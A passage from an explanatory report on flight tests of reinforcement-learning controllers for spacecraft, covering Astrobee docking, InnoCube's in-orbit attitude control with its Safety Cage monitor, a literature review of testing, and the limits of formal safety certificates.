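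The flight test took about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres: an undocking, two 20° rotations, a half-metre move, and two docking attempts, each preceded by a move into position. The first docking attempt failed. When the position error exceeded a preset threshold, Astrobee's error detection switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator started the second attempt, which succeeded even though the ground lost the signal.

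Chapin and colleagues suspect that the first attempt failed because the robot misjudged its position, but the data do not establish the cause. If they are right, the policy may have responded correctly to wrong information. A docking certificate would not have prevented this failure, because its proof assumes that the policy receives the true state. The fallback worked because it only had to detect a large error, whatever the cause.

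Chapin and colleagues leave verifiable safety guarantees to future research. A certificate for Astrobee would be much harder to prove than those for the docking spacecraft, because the robot moves and rotates freely in three dimensions, which takes 12 state variables to describe instead of four.

### Pointing a satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. It launched in January 2025, and on 30 October a learned policy turned it to a commanded orientation. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe this in *LeLaR* as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit.

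The policy sets the torque of three reaction wheels once a second. It has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and 39 inputs, which include the last two measurements of the satellite's orientation error, rotation and wheel speeds. Djebko and colleagues trained it entirely in simulation with a modified form of proximal policy optimization. They varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%, along with its orbit, sensor noise and magnetic disturbances, so that the policy would tolerate errors in the simulated model.

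The real wheels still behaved in ways the simulation had left out. They sometimes ignored commands for up to 20 seconds after the satellite switched them on, and they responded unreliably at low speeds. In December 2025 Djebko and colleagues ran two sets of manoeuvres. A manoeuvre succeeded if the satellite settled within 1° of the target on every axis for at least 15 seconds:

| Test | Learned policy succeeded | Default controller succeeded | Policy's average settling time in orbit | Policy's average settling time in simulation |
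|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated manoeuvre | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 66 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Varied manoeuvres | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 87 seconds | 50 seconds |

The policy handled the wheels' unexpected behaviour well, although it took nearly twice as long to settle as the simulation predicted. With only thirteen successes, the true failure rate for manoeuvres like these could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

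The comparison with the default controller is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Engineers had tuned that controller by hand for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17° in its most demanding mode. The default controller also gave smoother commands than the policy.

The 1° figure is also relative, because InnoCube tracked its orientation by adding up gyroscope readings, with no accurate external reference. The simulation allowed for a typical gyroscope bias of almost 0.1° per second on one axis, which would shift the estimate by nearly 6° in a minute if uncorrected. Djebko and colleagues had calibrated the gyroscopes in orbit, but some bias remained. The results therefore show that the policy followed the estimated orientation closely, but not that the satellite pointed within 1° of a fixed direction in space.

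A separate program, the Safety Cage, limited the harm a bad policy could do. It capped the wheel speeds at 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the third. It would switch the policy off and leave the satellite idle if the satellite rotated faster than 20° per second or broke another limit. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes, and the Safety Cage never had to intervene.

The wheel speed limits also bound how fast any policy can rotate the satellite, if the satellite and its wheels start at rest. A wheel at 1,500 revolutions per minute can then rotate the satellite at only about 12° per second. The satellite turns more easily about its third axis, so a wheel at 700 revolutions per minute could produce about 24° per second there, and the monitor would have to step in. Djebko and colleagues still call for research on formal verification to complement the Safety Cage.

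### How rare flight tests are

Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, reviewed 203 papers available by October 2026 and assigned each to one category of testing:

| Main form of testing | Papers |
|---|---|
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |
| Simulation under many random or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| Detailed simulation of the dynamics | 6 |
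| Flight processors or flight software | 2 |
| Control hardware connected to a simulation | 5 |
| Physical test platform on the ground | 4 |
| Orbit | 3 |

Only 14 papers, or 7%, fall in the last four categories. The three orbital papers describe two flights, InnoCube and Astrobee, because two of them cover the same Astrobee test. Lu and colleagues exclude an earlier experiment on the European satellite OPS-SAT, in which the team tested the surrounding software in orbit but the learned algorithm never controlled the satellite.

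Formal proofs and flight tests have so far mostly developed separately. One rendezvous study in the review applied neural network verification to its policy, but on a workstation. Lu and colleagues note that even the two successful flights provide limited evidence about complete missions with realistic failures.

### From a proof about a model to an approved vehicle

According to Breaking Defense, Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, said in April 2024 that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The X-62A could fly as a test aircraft because its pilots and safety trips protected it if the agent flew badly. An aircraft without them would need much stronger evidence about the agent itself.

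A Lyapunov barrier certificate could supply the part of that evidence about how the policy behaves in a defined region of states. Engineers would still have to show that they had chosen the right requirements, that the model and measurements were accurate enough, and that the flight computer ran the policy correctly.

A certificate proves only the requirements that someone writes down. Pilots discovered a missing requirement when they flew with Shield AI's early agent, which closed in too fast for a stable gunshot. Even a valid proof that the agent would never hit the ground or another aircraft would not have ruled this out.

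A small margin for model error would not cover the 20 seconds during which InnoCube's wheels did not respond to commands. At 5° per second, the highest starting rate about any axis in the final training, the satellite would turn 100° in that time. No policy could reliably make a certificate's value fall during the delay, so engineers would have to include it in the model or begin the guarantee only once the wheels respond.

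Flight data can reveal such errors. An engineer can predict each state from the previous one, compare the prediction with the telemetry, and check whether the largest difference is within the error the certificate tolerates. InnoCube's telemetry is public, so another team could try this, but it has only one sample every two seconds, while the policy acts every second.

The policy on board may also differ from the one in the proof. InnoCube reads its network from a file and runs it with custom code, so a damaged file or a programming mistake would change the policy. Comparing the flight computer's outputs with those of the verified network would catch many such errors. InnoCube's processor takes 38 milliseconds per decision, so it could produce more than two million outputs a day for comparison.

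Repeating the proof after every retraining would also slow a team like the X-62A's, which changes its agents often. Such a team may be better off using a filter or fallback during development and doing the proof only for the version it intends to keep.

Lu and colleagues recommend separating the properties of the policy network from those of the whole spacecraft. They suggest studying how verified operating regions, limits on model and sensor errors, and runtime safety systems could together support a case for the whole spacecraft. In such a design, a fallback could take over whenever the spacecraft left the region covered by the certificate.

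A certificate proved in advance adds the most when a vehicle has no safe fallback if its learned policy is switched off. InnoCube can tumble safely with its wheels off because its solar panels still produce enough power, and Astrobee can stop and hold its position. But a docking spacecraft that shuts off its thrusters 5 m from its target while closing at 0.2 m/s arrives about 25 seconds later, whether or not it is lined up to dock.
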